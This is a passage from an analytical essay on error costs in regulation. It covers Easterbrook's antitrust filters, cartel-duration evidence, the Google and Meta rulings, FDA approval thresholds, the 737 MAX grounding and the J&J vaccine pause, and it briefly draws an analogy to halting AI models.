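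Easterbrook also did not think that a harm must be permanent before a court may ban the conduct that causes it. McChesney (2010), in *Easterbrook on Errors*, explains that Easterbrook's followers expect cartels to break up by themselves, because each member can gain by undercutting the others. Easterbrook himself believed that cartels rarely last five years, but he still wanted courts to ban them because the ban gives up almost nothing of value. An authority could defend halting a category of AI models on the same ground if nearly all of them were dangerous, even if some of the harm would have faded without intervention.

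### The five filters

For everything between these extremes, Easterbrook proposed five questions that a court should ask before attempting a full inquiry. If the answer to any of them favoured the defendant, the case would end.

The first question is whether the defendants have market power, meaning that they can raise prices significantly without losing so many sales that the increase is unprofitable. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of small grocers for dividing up the territories where they sold their shared "Topco" brand. The grocers had a small share of a fiercely competitive business. Easterbrook thought a quick look at that share would have shown that the arrangement couldn't hurt shoppers, whatever its purpose.

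The second is whether the defendants could profit by harming consumers. American television makers had accused Japanese firms of trying to drive them out of business by selling sets below cost for at least fifteen years. Easterbrook calculated that to recover such losses with interest, the Japanese firms would need to run a cartel for at least thirty years, longer than any in history, while keeping out Korean firms and any American firms that came back. He concluded that the Japanese firms had probably not sold below cost and were simply competing hard.

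If the defendants have both the power and the motive, the court asks whether the agreement is a naked cartel and condemns it if it is. The other three filters apply only to practices that might have some benefit.

Third, the court asks whether all or nearly all firms in the industry use the practice. If one television maker fixes the prices its dealers charge and others don't, dealers can still discount the other brands, so the practice can't support a cartel. This filter is extremely lenient towards arrangements between manufacturers and dealers. Easterbrook doubted that anyone could easily list ten cases in the history of antitrust that would survive it.

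The fourth filter concerns output. If sales rose after the firm adopted the practice, customers probably gained from it. If the evidence is too old, the court asks whether the firm has used the practice for about five years without losing much of its market share, and dismisses the case if it has. Easterbrook called five years arbitrary and would have allowed longer in industries that are hard to enter. But survival is evidence of benefit only if harmful practices tend to disappear within that period, which again assumes that markets correct themselves. In a market where monopolies last for decades, a court using this test would mistake a monopolist's lasting market share for evidence that the practice benefits customers.

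Last, the court looks at who is suing. When General Motors and Toyota planned to build cars together in California, Chrysler sued to stop them. If the venture had been a scheme to raise car prices, Chrysler could have charged more too. Easterbrook therefore inferred that Chrysler feared cheaper cars, and he concluded that the court should dismiss the suit. The inference is much weaker when a practice works by shutting rivals out, because then the rival and consumers may both lose. Baker argues that the case for restraint rests on mistaken assumptions, including the belief that complaining competitors manipulate antitrust institutions.

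Easterbrook accepted that each filter would let some harmful practices through, but he didn't calculate the combined effect of all five. If each filter wrongly dismissed 20 per cent of the harmful cases that reached it, independently of the others, only about a third of the harmful cases would reach a full inquiry. Easterbrook used the same kind of multiplication to show how small risks of a wrongful ban add up over ten separate suits.

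### Three cases in the Supreme Court

The television dispute reached the US Supreme Court in 1986 as *Matsushita*. The majority cited Easterbrook's article and called conspiracies to sell below cost "self-deterring", because the conspirators lose money if they fail. Two decades after the alleged conspiracy began, the American firms RCA and Zenith still had the largest shares of the US market for colour sets. The majority held that ambiguous evidence of such an implausible scheme was not enough to justify a trial. Four justices dissented, accusing the majority of preferring "its own economic theorizing" to an expert report that a jury should have weighed, and of assuming that the Japanese firms cared more about profit than growth.

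The U.S. Supreme Court took the argument further in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (*Trinko*, 2004). A 1996 statute required Verizon to share its local telephone network with competitors. When competitors complained that Verizon was leaving their customers' orders unfilled, federal and state regulators stepped in, which cost Verizon $13 million. A law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T then brought an antitrust suit over the same failures, and the Court rejected it. Justice Scalia's opinion cited the "cost of false positives" as a reason not to extend monopolisation law, and repeated a warning from *Matsushita* that mistaken condemnations chill the competition antitrust exists to protect.

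In *Credit Suisse Securities (USA) LLC v. Billing* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how investment banks had sold newly listed shares during the boom of the late 1990s. Fortune's *Supremes reject antitrust class action over IPO shenanigans* (2007) reports that investors accused the banks of together making buyers promise to bid up the price later, pay excessive commissions on other trades, or take less valuable shares as well. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates such sales, wanted the Court to block the antitrust suit, but the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers did not. The majority sided with the SEC. The line between permitted and forbidden sales methods was fine and could move, and the majority feared that antitrust courts would make "unusually serious mistakes" in drawing it. Justice Stevens would have dismissed the suit on other grounds. Troutman's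 *Supreme Court Finds Implied Antitrust Immunity in IPO Laddering Dispute* reports his objection that the risk of judicial error should play no role in deciding a question of law.

In each of these decisions, the public had some protection besides the market and the court. The *Matsushita* majority observed that so many firms could recover their losses only by fixing prices later, when enforcers could detect and punish them. In *Trinko* the telephone regulators had already acted, and Scalia wrote that the benefits of antitrust are worth its disadvantages where no other body does the same work. In *Credit Suisse* the SEC remained in charge. The three cases therefore support restraint by a court when another enforcer can act, but they give much less support to restraint by an authority that is itself the last safeguard, as the body with the power to halt an AI model might be.

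### Practices nobody has seen before

In *The Limits of Antitrust in the New Economy*, Geoffrey Manne and Joshua Wright (2009) extended the argument to industries where firms compete mainly by inventing things. They describe a recurring sequence in which a firm does something new, economists explain it as an attempt to monopolise, courts turn hostile, and later research finds that the practice usually helped consumers. They blame this partly on incentives. Economists advance their careers by publishing models in which markets fail, while a firm that found its methods by trial and error struggles to defend them in terms a court will accept.

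Courts are then more likely to wrongly ban innovations than familiar conduct, and those bans do more harm, as Manne and Wright argued in *Innovation and the Limits of Antitrust* (2010). Either effect alone can change a decision. A court that exaggerates the danger of new things may ban a practice that is probably harmless. Even a court that judges the danger correctly should tolerate some practices that are probably harmful, if banning them would discourage enough later inventions. Like Easterbrook, Manne and Wright want generalist judges to decide such cases with simple filters rather than by studying the latest economic theory.

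In *Testimony of Geoffrey A. Manne on Commercializing Innovation*, Manne argued for erring toward inaction before a congressional subcommittee while Google was trying to buy the flight-software company ITA. He disclosed that Google had supported his institute. He said that intervention "tends to be final", whereas inaction allows time for a beneficial practice's value to become clear, and the market and later enforcers can still deal with any harm.

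Manne and Wright rely on only part of the historical record. Economists later defended some practices that courts had condemned, which shows that wrongful bans happen. But courts can also miss the danger in an unfamiliar practice, as easily as they can miss its benefit. Showing that wrongful bans are the more common mistake would therefore also require a count of the new practices that courts allowed and that turned out to be harmful.

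In *Error Costs in Digital Markets*, Manne concedes that evidence for Easterbrook's presumption is hard to find, but argues that evidence against it is just as scarce and that this ignorance is itself a reason for it. Ignorance can't justify the presumption, because a court that knew neither how often new practices do harm nor how much harm each kind of error does would have no reason to lean either way. To justify leaning towards inaction, a court needs some grounds to believe that markets will undo the harm it misses sooner than later courts will overturn its mistaken bans. Baker also rejects the assumption that bad precedents last longer than market power.

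## Do markets in fact repair the harms that courts let pass?

Easterbrook never measured how fast markets repair harms that courts allow or how fast courts drop mistaken bans, but researchers have since collected evidence on both. The best evidence is about cartels, because prosecutors' files usually show roughly when a cartel began and ended.

### How long cartels last

Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. Most sold industrial goods, and two-fifths were in chemicals. The study measured each cartel's duration from the first known agreement between any two members until the members gave up trying to collude. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven. Baker cites the published figures to dispute Easterbrook's belief that cartels rarely last five years.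 According to Baker, 28 per cent lasted at least a decade and 10 per cent lasted 17 years or more.

Baker adds that antitrust enforcement ended 80 per cent of these cartels, which means many would probably have lasted longer against market forces alone. The cartels ended for more mixed reasons than that figure suggests.

| What ended the cartel | Number of cartels | Average life |
|---|---|---|
| An investigation that did not start with a voluntary confession | 49 | 7.8 years |
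| A member's confession in return for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 years |
| Growing competition from producers outside the cartel | 7 | 6.4 years |
| Cheating by members | 6 | 7.7 years |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 years |

Levenstein and Suslow count the amnesty cases among the cartels that economic forces helped to end, because a firm confesses when the cartel is no longer worth keeping. Rhône-Poulenc, a chemical company, told the European Commission about its methionine cartel, which no longer had much effect on prices because Monsanto, a large and growing producer, refused to join. It said nothing about a cartel in methylglucamine, where it and one other firm controlled the whole world market. Counted this way, economic forces helped to end 30 of the 81 cartels. But a firm has no reason to seek amnesty unless it fears a penalty, so the law also helped to end the cartels in the 17 amnesty cases.

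In seven cases competition did what Easterbrook expected. Chinese producers raised their share of the world market for vitamin B6 from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993, and the cartel gave up the next year. However, 36 per cent of the cartels took steps to keep competitors out, such as refusing to license technology, buying up new entrants or starting price wars against them. Powerpipe, a competitor, accused a cartel of pipe makers of luring away its key managers and trying to drive it out of business. It complained to the European Commission, so in that case the entrant needed an enforcer's help.

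Convicted cartels may not be typical. Levenstein and Suslow suspect that many short-lived cartels go unnoticed, which would make their estimate of average cartel life too high. Other researchers have argued that undetected cartels must last longer, which would make it too low. Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, show that neither conclusion necessarily follows. If every cartel runs the same yearly risk of collapse and of discovery, investigators catch the same share of cartels at every age, and the convicted ones are a fair sample. The sample is biased when cartels differ in these risks, but Harrington and Wei estimate that the bias is modest. They put the chance that a cartel collapses or is discovered at 17 per cent a year, which implies an average life of about six years. That figure combines the effects of markets and enforcement, so we can't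 tell from it how long cartels would last if nobody prosecuted them.

Evidence from times and places without much enforcement is mixed. According to *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*, before price-fixing became illegal nearly everywhere, most cartels ended through war or disputes over market shares. Earlier studies of international cartels, going back to the late nineteenth century, found average lifespans of 5.3 to 8.3 years. This gives Easterbrook some support, because cartels that seldom faced prosecution lasted no longer than those that prosecutors break up today. But in the study with the longest average, the outbreak of the Second World War cut short 43 of the 71 cartels.

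In Finland, by contrast, cartels tended to persist once they had formed. Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen (2018), in *Cartels Uncovered*, studied the country's manufacturing industries from 1951 to 1990, when cartels were legal, using a statistical model that allows for gaps in the records of which industries had a cartel in a given year. By 1990 almost every industry had one. Finland may be the better guide to what happens when courts wrongly tolerate a practice, because firms can then use it openly. It also shows why the life of a single cartel can understate the harm. If a cartel collapses after six years and its members form another, their customers have gained only a short break.

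### Why high prices may not attract competitors

A single dominant firm has no partners who might cheat or confess, so its market usually corrects itself only if competitors enter or grow. Ezrachi and Gilo (2009) argue in *Are excessive prices really self-correcting?* that in most cases excessive prices will not attract viable entrants. A newcomer cares about the price it can charge after it enters, and the dominant firm may cut its own price as soon as the newcomer arrives.

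Suppose a dominant firm charges $15 for a product that costs $10 to make, and a competing factory would cost $100 million. If the price stayed at $15, a newcomer selling five million units a year would earn $25 million annually and recover its investment in four years. If the dominant firm responded by cutting the price to $10.50, recovering the investment would take forty years. Investors who expect that response will stay away, and the dominant firm can go on charging $15. A high price does attract entry if outsiders can infer something useful from it, for example that the dominant firm has high costs and couldn't afford a deep cut.

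Davies and Padilla reply that this theory is too weak to justify giving governments much more control over prices. Both work for a consultancy that has advised companies under investigation for excessive pricing. But in the version of their reply published by Compass Lexecon (2019), they also explain what would follow if the theory were right. A regulator could order a price cut without deterring entry, as long as an entrant could still make a profit at the new price. If Ezrachi and Gilo are right, both sides of the error-cost comparison therefore change, because a missed harm lasts longer and a mistaken price cut does less damage.

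Baker writes that nobody seriously maintains any longer that the mere threat of entry keeps airline fares down. Airlines once looked like the best case for rapid entry because they can move their aircraft to any route where fares are high, so some economists thought the threat would work even on a route with one carrier. William Baumol and Robert Willig, who helped to develop this theory, later accepted that airlines did not fit it perfectly.

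In 2005, David Evans and Jorge Padilla defended the view that markets correct themselves with a list of firms that had lost near-monopoly positions: General Motors, IBM, RCA, Kodak, Xerox, U.S. Steel and Harley-Davidson. Baker answers that most of them had kept those positions for decades. Evans and Padilla had acknowledged that the positions were "not ephemeral", and claimed only that competition puts some limit on how large monopoly profits become and how long they last. The list supports that modest claim, but it doesn't show that a court can ignore the losses in the meantime.

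Dominant firms can also obstruct the competition that is supposed to correct the harm they do. Microsoft held back the Netscape browser and the Java programming language because they threatened to make it easier for other operating systems to compete with Windows. A newspaper in Lorain, Ohio, tried to keep a local radio station from getting established, and Visa and MasterCard barred their member banks from issuing competing cards with new features. A court that waits for new technology to solve the problem in such cases is relying on what the defendant is accused of suppressing.

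Hovenkamp argues that economists were already abandoning Easterbrook's view of markets when he proposed it. By the 1980s they were finding models of imperfect competition, in which firms keep some power over prices, easier to test and more useful for policy. In Hovenkamp's view, American merger policy went wrong in the mid-1980s, and the error-cost framework survives mainly because firms that profit from weak enforcement promote it. That last claim is about motives, and the presumption could be right no matter who benefits from it.

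Evidence about profit margins is more relevant. Carlton (2023), in *Errors in Antitrust Enforcement Matter More than You Think*, accepts that market power has grown since the 1980s, perhaps substantially, though economists dispute the amount. If high margins usually attracted competitors within a few years, a decades-long rise would be surprising. Part of the rise may be innocent, for example if firms now spend more on software and research before they sell anything and need higher margins to recover the cost.

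### How long mistaken rulings last

The best example for Easterbrook's side is the ban on resale price maintenance, in which a manufacturer sets the lowest price shops may charge for its product. The US Supreme Court banned the practice outright in 1911 and overturned the ban in 2007. If the ban was a mistake, it took 96 years to correct, far longer than almost any cartel has lasted.

But the ban was much weaker for most of that time than at the start. In 1919 the Court allowed a manufacturer to announce its prices in advance and stop supplying any shop that undercut them, which gave well-advised firms a legal way to get much the same result. From 1952 to 1975 Congress let states permit resale price maintenance in certain industries. In the 1980s the Court made such cases harder to prove.

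The ban may not have been a mistake. After 2007 some states kept bans of their own, so Alexander MacKay and David Smith could compare nine states where a ban most likely still applied with 15 where courts would most likely judge each case on its merits. Their unpublished study, as Baker describes it, used shopping records for more than 1,000 product categories. Where prices had changed, they were usually higher in the more permissive states, and sales were usually lower. Higher prices alone could mean that manufacturers were keeping prices up so that shops could afford to give better service, but better service should have increased sales. Critics including Wright question how much the study proves, and MacKay and Smith did not check systematically which manufacturers fixed prices. If MacKay and Smith are right, the mistake was the Court's 2007 decision to permit a practice that usually does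 harm.

Other bad rulings did not last as long, and Baker gives two main examples. The Court dropped the ban on sales territories in 1977, after ten years. In 1933 it let a group of coal producers sell through a joint agency, and in 1940 it implicitly abandoned that ruling. The second example is weaker evidence against Easterbrook, because the Court's mistake was to allow a practice rather than ban one.

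A mistaken permission can become entrenched in precedent just as a mistaken ban can, and some of the harms it allows end only when a court changes the rule. When a maker of generic drugs challenges a patent, the patent's owner sometimes pays it to drop the challenge and delay selling its version. Lower courts generally upheld these deals for about a decade, until the Supreme Court exposed them to antitrust suits in 2013. The FTC estimated that they cost consumers about $3.5 billion a year. The market was poorly placed to correct this harm because the payments were meant to delay the competitors who would have corrected it.

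### What a slow correction costs

A simple formula shows how much these differences in duration matter. Suppose a mistake costs society an amount L each year, and λ is the yearly rate at which such mistakes get corrected, so that the average one lasts 1/λ years. Suppose also that society discounts future losses at a rate r. The probability that the mistake is still in force after t years is e^(−λt), and a loss at that date counts for e^(−rt) of the same loss today. Adding up the losses over all future years gives

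expected cost = L / (r + λ)

With a discount rate of 5 per cent, a cartel with an expected life of eight years costs L/(0.05 + 0.125), or about 5.7L. A mistaken precedent with an expected life of 96 years costs about 16.6L. The precedent lasts twelve times as long but costs only about three times as much, because losses in the distant future count for little today. Even a permanent ban would cost no more than 20L.

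These figures are an illustration, not an estimate of what any cartel or precedent has cost. They also depend on the discount rate. The precedent costs nearly five times as much as the cartel at 2 per cent, and twelve times as much with no discounting.

How long a mistake lasts also affects how sure a court should be before it bans something. The table applies the threshold formula, C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), to two mistakes that do equal damage each year, again at a 5 per cent discount rate.

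| Expected life of a mistaken ban | Expected life of a tolerated harm | Cost of the ban | Cost of the harm | Threshold probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 years | 8 years | 16.6L | 5.7L | 74% |
| 10 years | 8 years | 6.7L | 5.7L | 54% |
| 10 years | 30 years | 6.7L | 12L | 36% |

The first row gives Easterbrook's presumption real support, but that support almost disappears if courts correct their mistakes within about ten years. In the last row, where a dominant firm keeps its position for thirty years, the court should lean towards intervening. A single presumption for all of antitrust would ignore these differences.

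Equal yearly damage is a strong assumption. Devlin and Jacobs (2010), in *Antitrust error*, point out that a firm barred from the best business method will usually find another nearly as good. Society then loses only the difference. If the substitute delivers 80 per cent of the benefit, the cost of the 96-year precedent falls from 16.6L to 3.3L, less than that of the eight-year cartel. They object that American law treats errors as equally likely and equally costly across very different kinds of conduct, and they want separate rules for mergers, predatory pricing, drug-patent settlements and so on. A missed harm may last especially long where network effects are strong, that is, where a product becomes much more valuable as more people use it. Devlin and Jacobs don't favour stricter enforcement everywhere, though, and think courts should be very suspicious of private suits.

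Carlton, who also works for Compass Lexecon, argues that both kinds of mistake cost more than analysts usually assume. In Easterbrook's comparison, the monopoly that raised the price from $10 to $11 cost society about $5, because the ten lost buyers valued the product at no more than $1 above the $10 it cost to make. But in most markets, the price is already somewhat above cost. If the practice instead raises the price from $11 to $12 and again loses ten sales, each lost buyer valued the product at between $11 and $12, so society loses about $15.

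A wrongful ban can also cost more in such a market. If a merger would have cut the price from $12 to $11, blocking it forfeits the same $15, plus any savings in production costs. Carlton concludes that antitrust can do both more good and more harm than people think. Still, his correction weakens Easterbrook's claim that a wrongful ban costs much more than wrongly allowing a monopoly. In the original example, banning the practice that cut costs by 2 per cent did four times as much damage as the monopoly. With the price already at $11, the same ban loses $18 on the 90 units, only 1.2 times the monopoly's $15. The ratio would be higher if the saving also led the firm to lower its price and sell more.

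### Google and Meta in 2025

Two American judges recently had to decide whether new technology was already weakening a long-dominant company. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search, chiefly through contracts that paid Apple, Samsung and others to make its search engine the default on their devices. Google's share of American searches had grown from about 80 per cent in 2009 to nearly 90 per cent in 2020.

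The government asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser and stop paying for default positions. He refused both requests in September 2025, writing that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". At the 2023 trial, no witness had described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines. By the 2025 remedies hearings, people were taking some of their questions to chatbots, whose makers had the money and technology to challenge Google. Mehta also feared that ending the payments would hurt phone makers and browser developers that relied on them.

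But Mehta did not leave it to the market to restore competition. He barred Google from making exclusive contracts, including for its chatbot, Gemini, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He also said he might reconsider a ban on payments if competition did not recover. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government appealed in February.

In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg rejected the FTC's attempt to make Meta undo its 2012 purchase of Instagram and its 2014 purchase of WhatsApp. The FTC argued that Meta had bought its competitors to keep a monopoly in apps for sharing with friends and family. Boasberg held that the FTC had to prove Meta had a monopoly now, whether or not it had one in the past. Americans were spending only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook, and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram, looking at posts from friends. They spent most of the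 rest on videos and other material from strangers, much like what TikTok and YouTube offer. When one of these services went offline or a government banned it, many users moved to the others. Boasberg concluded that they competed in the same market and that Meta did not dominate it. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

The Meta ruling is weaker evidence that markets correct themselves than it may look. Boasberg did not decide whether the purchases had harmed users in earlier years, so there may have been no harm to repair. If there was, the repair took up to 13 years from the Instagram purchase, and the ruling gave users nothing for the years in between.

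Competition did not return in either case the way Easterbrook described, with high prices attracting other sellers of the same product. People paid nothing to use Google or Facebook, and the new competitors offered something different. Advertising profits may have encouraged investors, but chatbots also depended on advances in AI whose timing no court could have controlled. Mehta and Boasberg could at least examine competitors that already existed, but a judge who had excused Google in 2009 because competition would eventually return could not have known that the first serious challenge was more than ten years away.

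## What have drug approval, aviation and vaccine pauses shown about the two errors?

Mistakes by drug regulators and aviation authorities can kill people, whereas when a court wrongly tolerates a monopoly, customers overpay until competitors arrive. Researchers have tried to count these deaths, so medicine and aviation have estimates of the harm from each type of error, which antitrust mostly lacks.

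Papers on drug approval reverse the labels used so far. In a drug trial, a "positive" is a finding that the drug works, so a false positive, or Type I error, means approving a drug that doesn't. Under the earlier labels, that mistake is a false negative, and keeping a good drug off the market is a false positive.

### The drugs that never arrived

Before 1962, American law required a company to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Then thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The FDA had never approved it, but the scandal led Congress to amend the law to require proof of effectiveness as well.

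The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, asked whether patients had gained from the 1962 change. Peltzman used the earlier pattern to predict how many new drugs companies would have launched without it, and used the demand for new drugs to estimate the value of the missing ones. Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), an admiring profile, Peltzman also found that the cost of developing a drug doubled, weaker competition cost consumers an extra $50 million a year, and the missing drugs cost a net $300–400 million a year in preventable illness and death.

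Peltzman found no drop in the share of useless drugs among those that reached patients, which the amendments would have caused if they had worked as Congress intended. A law that stops good and bad drugs in equal proportion has a discriminability of zero, like a lottery. It avoids some false negatives, but only by producing false positives at the same rate.

Critics soon responded, including McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) in a published comment. The weakest part of the estimate is its prediction of what would have happened without the law. Companies may have been running out of easy discoveries, or thalidomide may have made them more careful anyway. A comparison with British drug firms suggests that the amendments explain only part of the American decline. Sales are also a doubtful measure of a drug's value, since doctors can keep prescribing a useless drug for years. And eight years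 is too short a period to measure well the value of preventing a disaster as rare as thalidomide.

*Peltzman Revisited* similarly weighs gains against losses for a more recent change. In 2017, the United States made it easier to sell generic drugs. More manufacturers then entered the market, and prices fell. Easier copying discourages innovation, but the paper estimates that consumers gained more than they lost.

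### A different threshold for each disease

The FDA usually asks for trial results strong enough that a useless drug would have a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) instead calculates a separate threshold for each disease that minimises the expected harm from both errors.

An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) sets out the method in detail. The cost of blocking an effective drug depends on how bad the disease is. They measured severity as

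(deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease)

where a year of mild illness counts for much less than a year of severe illness. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. For the cost of approving a useless drug, they applied the same formula to the side effects of medical treatment in general, which gave 0.07. They assumed that a drug entering its final trial has an even chance of working, then looked for the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected cost.

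| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Compared with 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 11 times |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 6.7 times |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 5.8 times |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 3.2 times |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 1.3 times |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | about half |
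| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | about half |

The 2019 version gives 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. So the FDA's convention is too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others.

These figures are error rates, but the threshold formula gives the same answer in terms of how sure a regulator must be before refusing a drug. For pancreatic cancer, it should refuse only if it is more than 0.71/(0.71 + 0.07), or 91 per cent, sure that the drug is useless. For prostate cancer, the threshold is 42 per cent. Trial size matters too, because every extra patient delays the result for everyone else. The best trial has 1,027 patients in each group for pancreatic cancer and 2,414 for prostate cancer.

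Suppose companies ran that smaller trial on 1,000 drugs for pancreatic cancer, half of them effective. With the conventional pass mark, the FDA would approve about 12 useless drugs and block about 96 effective ones. With the disease-specific mark, it would approve about 139 useless drugs and block about 6 effective ones. The total number of mistakes would rise from about 108 to about 145, but on Montazerhodjat and Lo's figures they would do about a fifth as much harm.

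The figure for blocked drugs is probably too high. It counts the whole burden of the disease as the harm from each wrongful refusal, as if the drug would have cured everyone, but the trial is designed to detect a fairly small effect. If a drug for pancreatic cancer removed only a tenth of the burden, the two errors would do about the same harm per patient, and most of the argument for leniency would disappear. The table in the 2015 paper includes a form of viral pneumonia with roughly that severity and a similarly small number of patients, and the best threshold for it is 4.5 per cent.

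A lenient threshold may also change which drugs companies submit. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) models a company that knows more about its drug than the regulator does, and puts the cost of final trials at $50 million. If a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing, testing it is profitable only if approval is worth more than $2 billion. If the chance is 27.9 per cent, approval need only be worth more than about $180 million. More useless drugs would then enter trials, and the assumption that a drug has an even chance of working would no longer hold. However, insurers and lawsuits also deter companies from selling drugs that don't work, and the paper suggests that the FDA could loosen its standard in one of the cases it examines.

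In a 2026 draft guidance, the FDA explained how companies may use Bayesian methods, which combine earlier evidence with new trial data. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), the added flexibility comes with stricter checks of the trial's design beforehand. Calibrating a trial to the conventional error rate is still one accepted approach.

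### A halt that came too late

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft was a Boeing 737 MAX, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the year before. A faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, so software called MCAS, which Boeing had not told pilots about, repeatedly pushed the nose down.

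On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond to this kind of failure, and Boeing worked on new software. On 3 December FAA staff prepared a risk analysis, which estimated that without new software the fleet could suffer more than 15 fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over 30 years (House Transportation Committee Democratic majority staff, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020). The FAA let the aircraft keep flying. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more between the first crash and 10 March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines MAX went down six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

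The FAA's prediction of 15 more fatal Boeing 737 Max crashes covered the lifetime of a planned fleet of 4,800 aircraft. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives the figure as 15.4. The FAA expected the new software by July 2019, so its decision in December whether to ground the aircraft depended on the risk over about seven months, with some 400 in service. If the predicted crashes are spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years, there is one for every 9,400 aircraft-years, or a chance of about 2.5 per cent before July. Marco Eagle gives the fleet's life as 45 years, which would lower the chance to 1.7 per cent. A regulator could have defended accepting that risk if grounding the fleet was expensive enough.

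The flaw in the FAA's analysis was its assumption that only one pilot in a hundred would fail to react properly. If one in ten failed, the chance of another crash before July would have been over 20 per cent. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, when FAA guidance allowed four, and had described the result as catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. Aerospace America reported that Steve Dickson, who led the FAA by the time Congress held hearings, defended the decision by saying the agency had believed its directive was enough for the time being.

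The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash. Engineers in its Seattle office had recommended grounding it while the investigation continued, because the two accidents looked alike. One preliminary analysis estimated a 25 per cent chance of another crash within 60 days, according to the NZ Herald's account of a later review by the Transportation Department's inspector general. The December figures imply a chance of less than 1 per cent over the same period.

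The same review contains a defence of the delay. Wallace notes in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers' 737 Max grounding recommendation* that some data suggested the crashes had different causes. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* explains that officials also wanted better evidence because the first flight data were hard to interpret. But the FAA could have studied the same data with the aircraft grounded. At a 25 per cent risk of a crash over 60 days, with about 190 deaths per crash, each day of waiting added nearly one expected death.

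### Ten days without a vaccine

On 13 April 2021 American health authorities recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's single-dose Covid-19 vaccine. Six of about 6.8 million recipients had developed a rare and severe type of blood clot (Advisory Board, *Is the J&J vaccine 'pause' fueling vaccine hesitancy?*, 2021). The pause lasted ten days.

By 21 April the authorities had confirmed the clotting syndrome in 15 people, all women, after nearly 8 million doses, or about two cases per million. Three of them had died. MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, give a rate of 7 cases per million doses for women aged 18 to 49 and 0.9 for older women. Over a month, a million doses given to the younger group would prevent 297 hospital admissions and 6 deaths from Covid-19, against those 7 cases of clotting. The same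 number given to the older group would prevent 394 deaths. The government's vaccine advisers voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination for all adults, and the FDA added a warning. Those who voted against wanted a stronger warning for younger women.

The advisers had estimates that resuming vaccination at half the earlier pace would prevent 586 to 1,435 deaths over six months and cause about 26 cases of the syndrome. At that rate, ten days without the vaccine would lead to roughly 30 to 80 more deaths and prevent one or two cases, if nobody who missed a dose got another vaccine or a later appointment. Many people presumably did, so the number of additional deaths was lower. Because of the pause, doctors also learned to recognise the syndrome and not to treat it with heparin, a common drug for clots. These figures don't include that benefit.

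The pause could have done much more harm if it had put people off vaccination altogether. *Estimating COVID-19 Infections, Hospitalizations, and Deaths Following the US Vaccination Campaigns* projects that vaccinating at half the actual pace would have led to about 77,000 more American deaths by the end of June 2021. Advisory Board reported that daily doses fell by 13 per cent in a week, from 3.38 million to 2.95 million. But many of the keenest people had already had their first dose by then, so some decline was likely even without the pause.

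In a Stanford undergraduate thesis, *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process*, Kohler (2022) modelled the vaccine rollout like the spread of a new technology to predict how it would have gone without the pause. By mid-June, the number of first doses given was 11 million below the prediction. The shortfall affected every brand and could have caused as many as 500 deaths.

Surveys, however, suggest that the pause did not greatly increase vaccine hesitancy. Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, tracked the share of unvaccinated people who were hesitant or opposed. It rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 during it, then levelled off. They concluded that the pause was unlikely to be a major barrier to vaccination. The COVID States Project (2021), which interviewed some of the same people before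 and after, also thought major harm very unlikely. These averages may hide a loss of confidence in particular groups. In a KFF poll, 7 per cent of unvaccinated adults said the news made them less likely to want any Covid-19 vaccine, but the figure was 18 per cent among Hispanic women.

Europe came closer to an experiment, because 19 countries briefly suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021 over similar clots and 9 others did not. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared the two groups. Uptake of first doses, counting all vaccines, ended up 0.52 percentage points lower in the countries that paused. That difference could easily be chance, since the published statistics imply a margin of error of about six points either way. Kohler's 11 million people were about 4 per cent of American adults, so the European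 result doesn't rule out an effect of that size. The direct effects of the American pause were small, but any loss of confidence it caused could have led to anywhere from almost no deaths to several hundred.

### Who gets the blame

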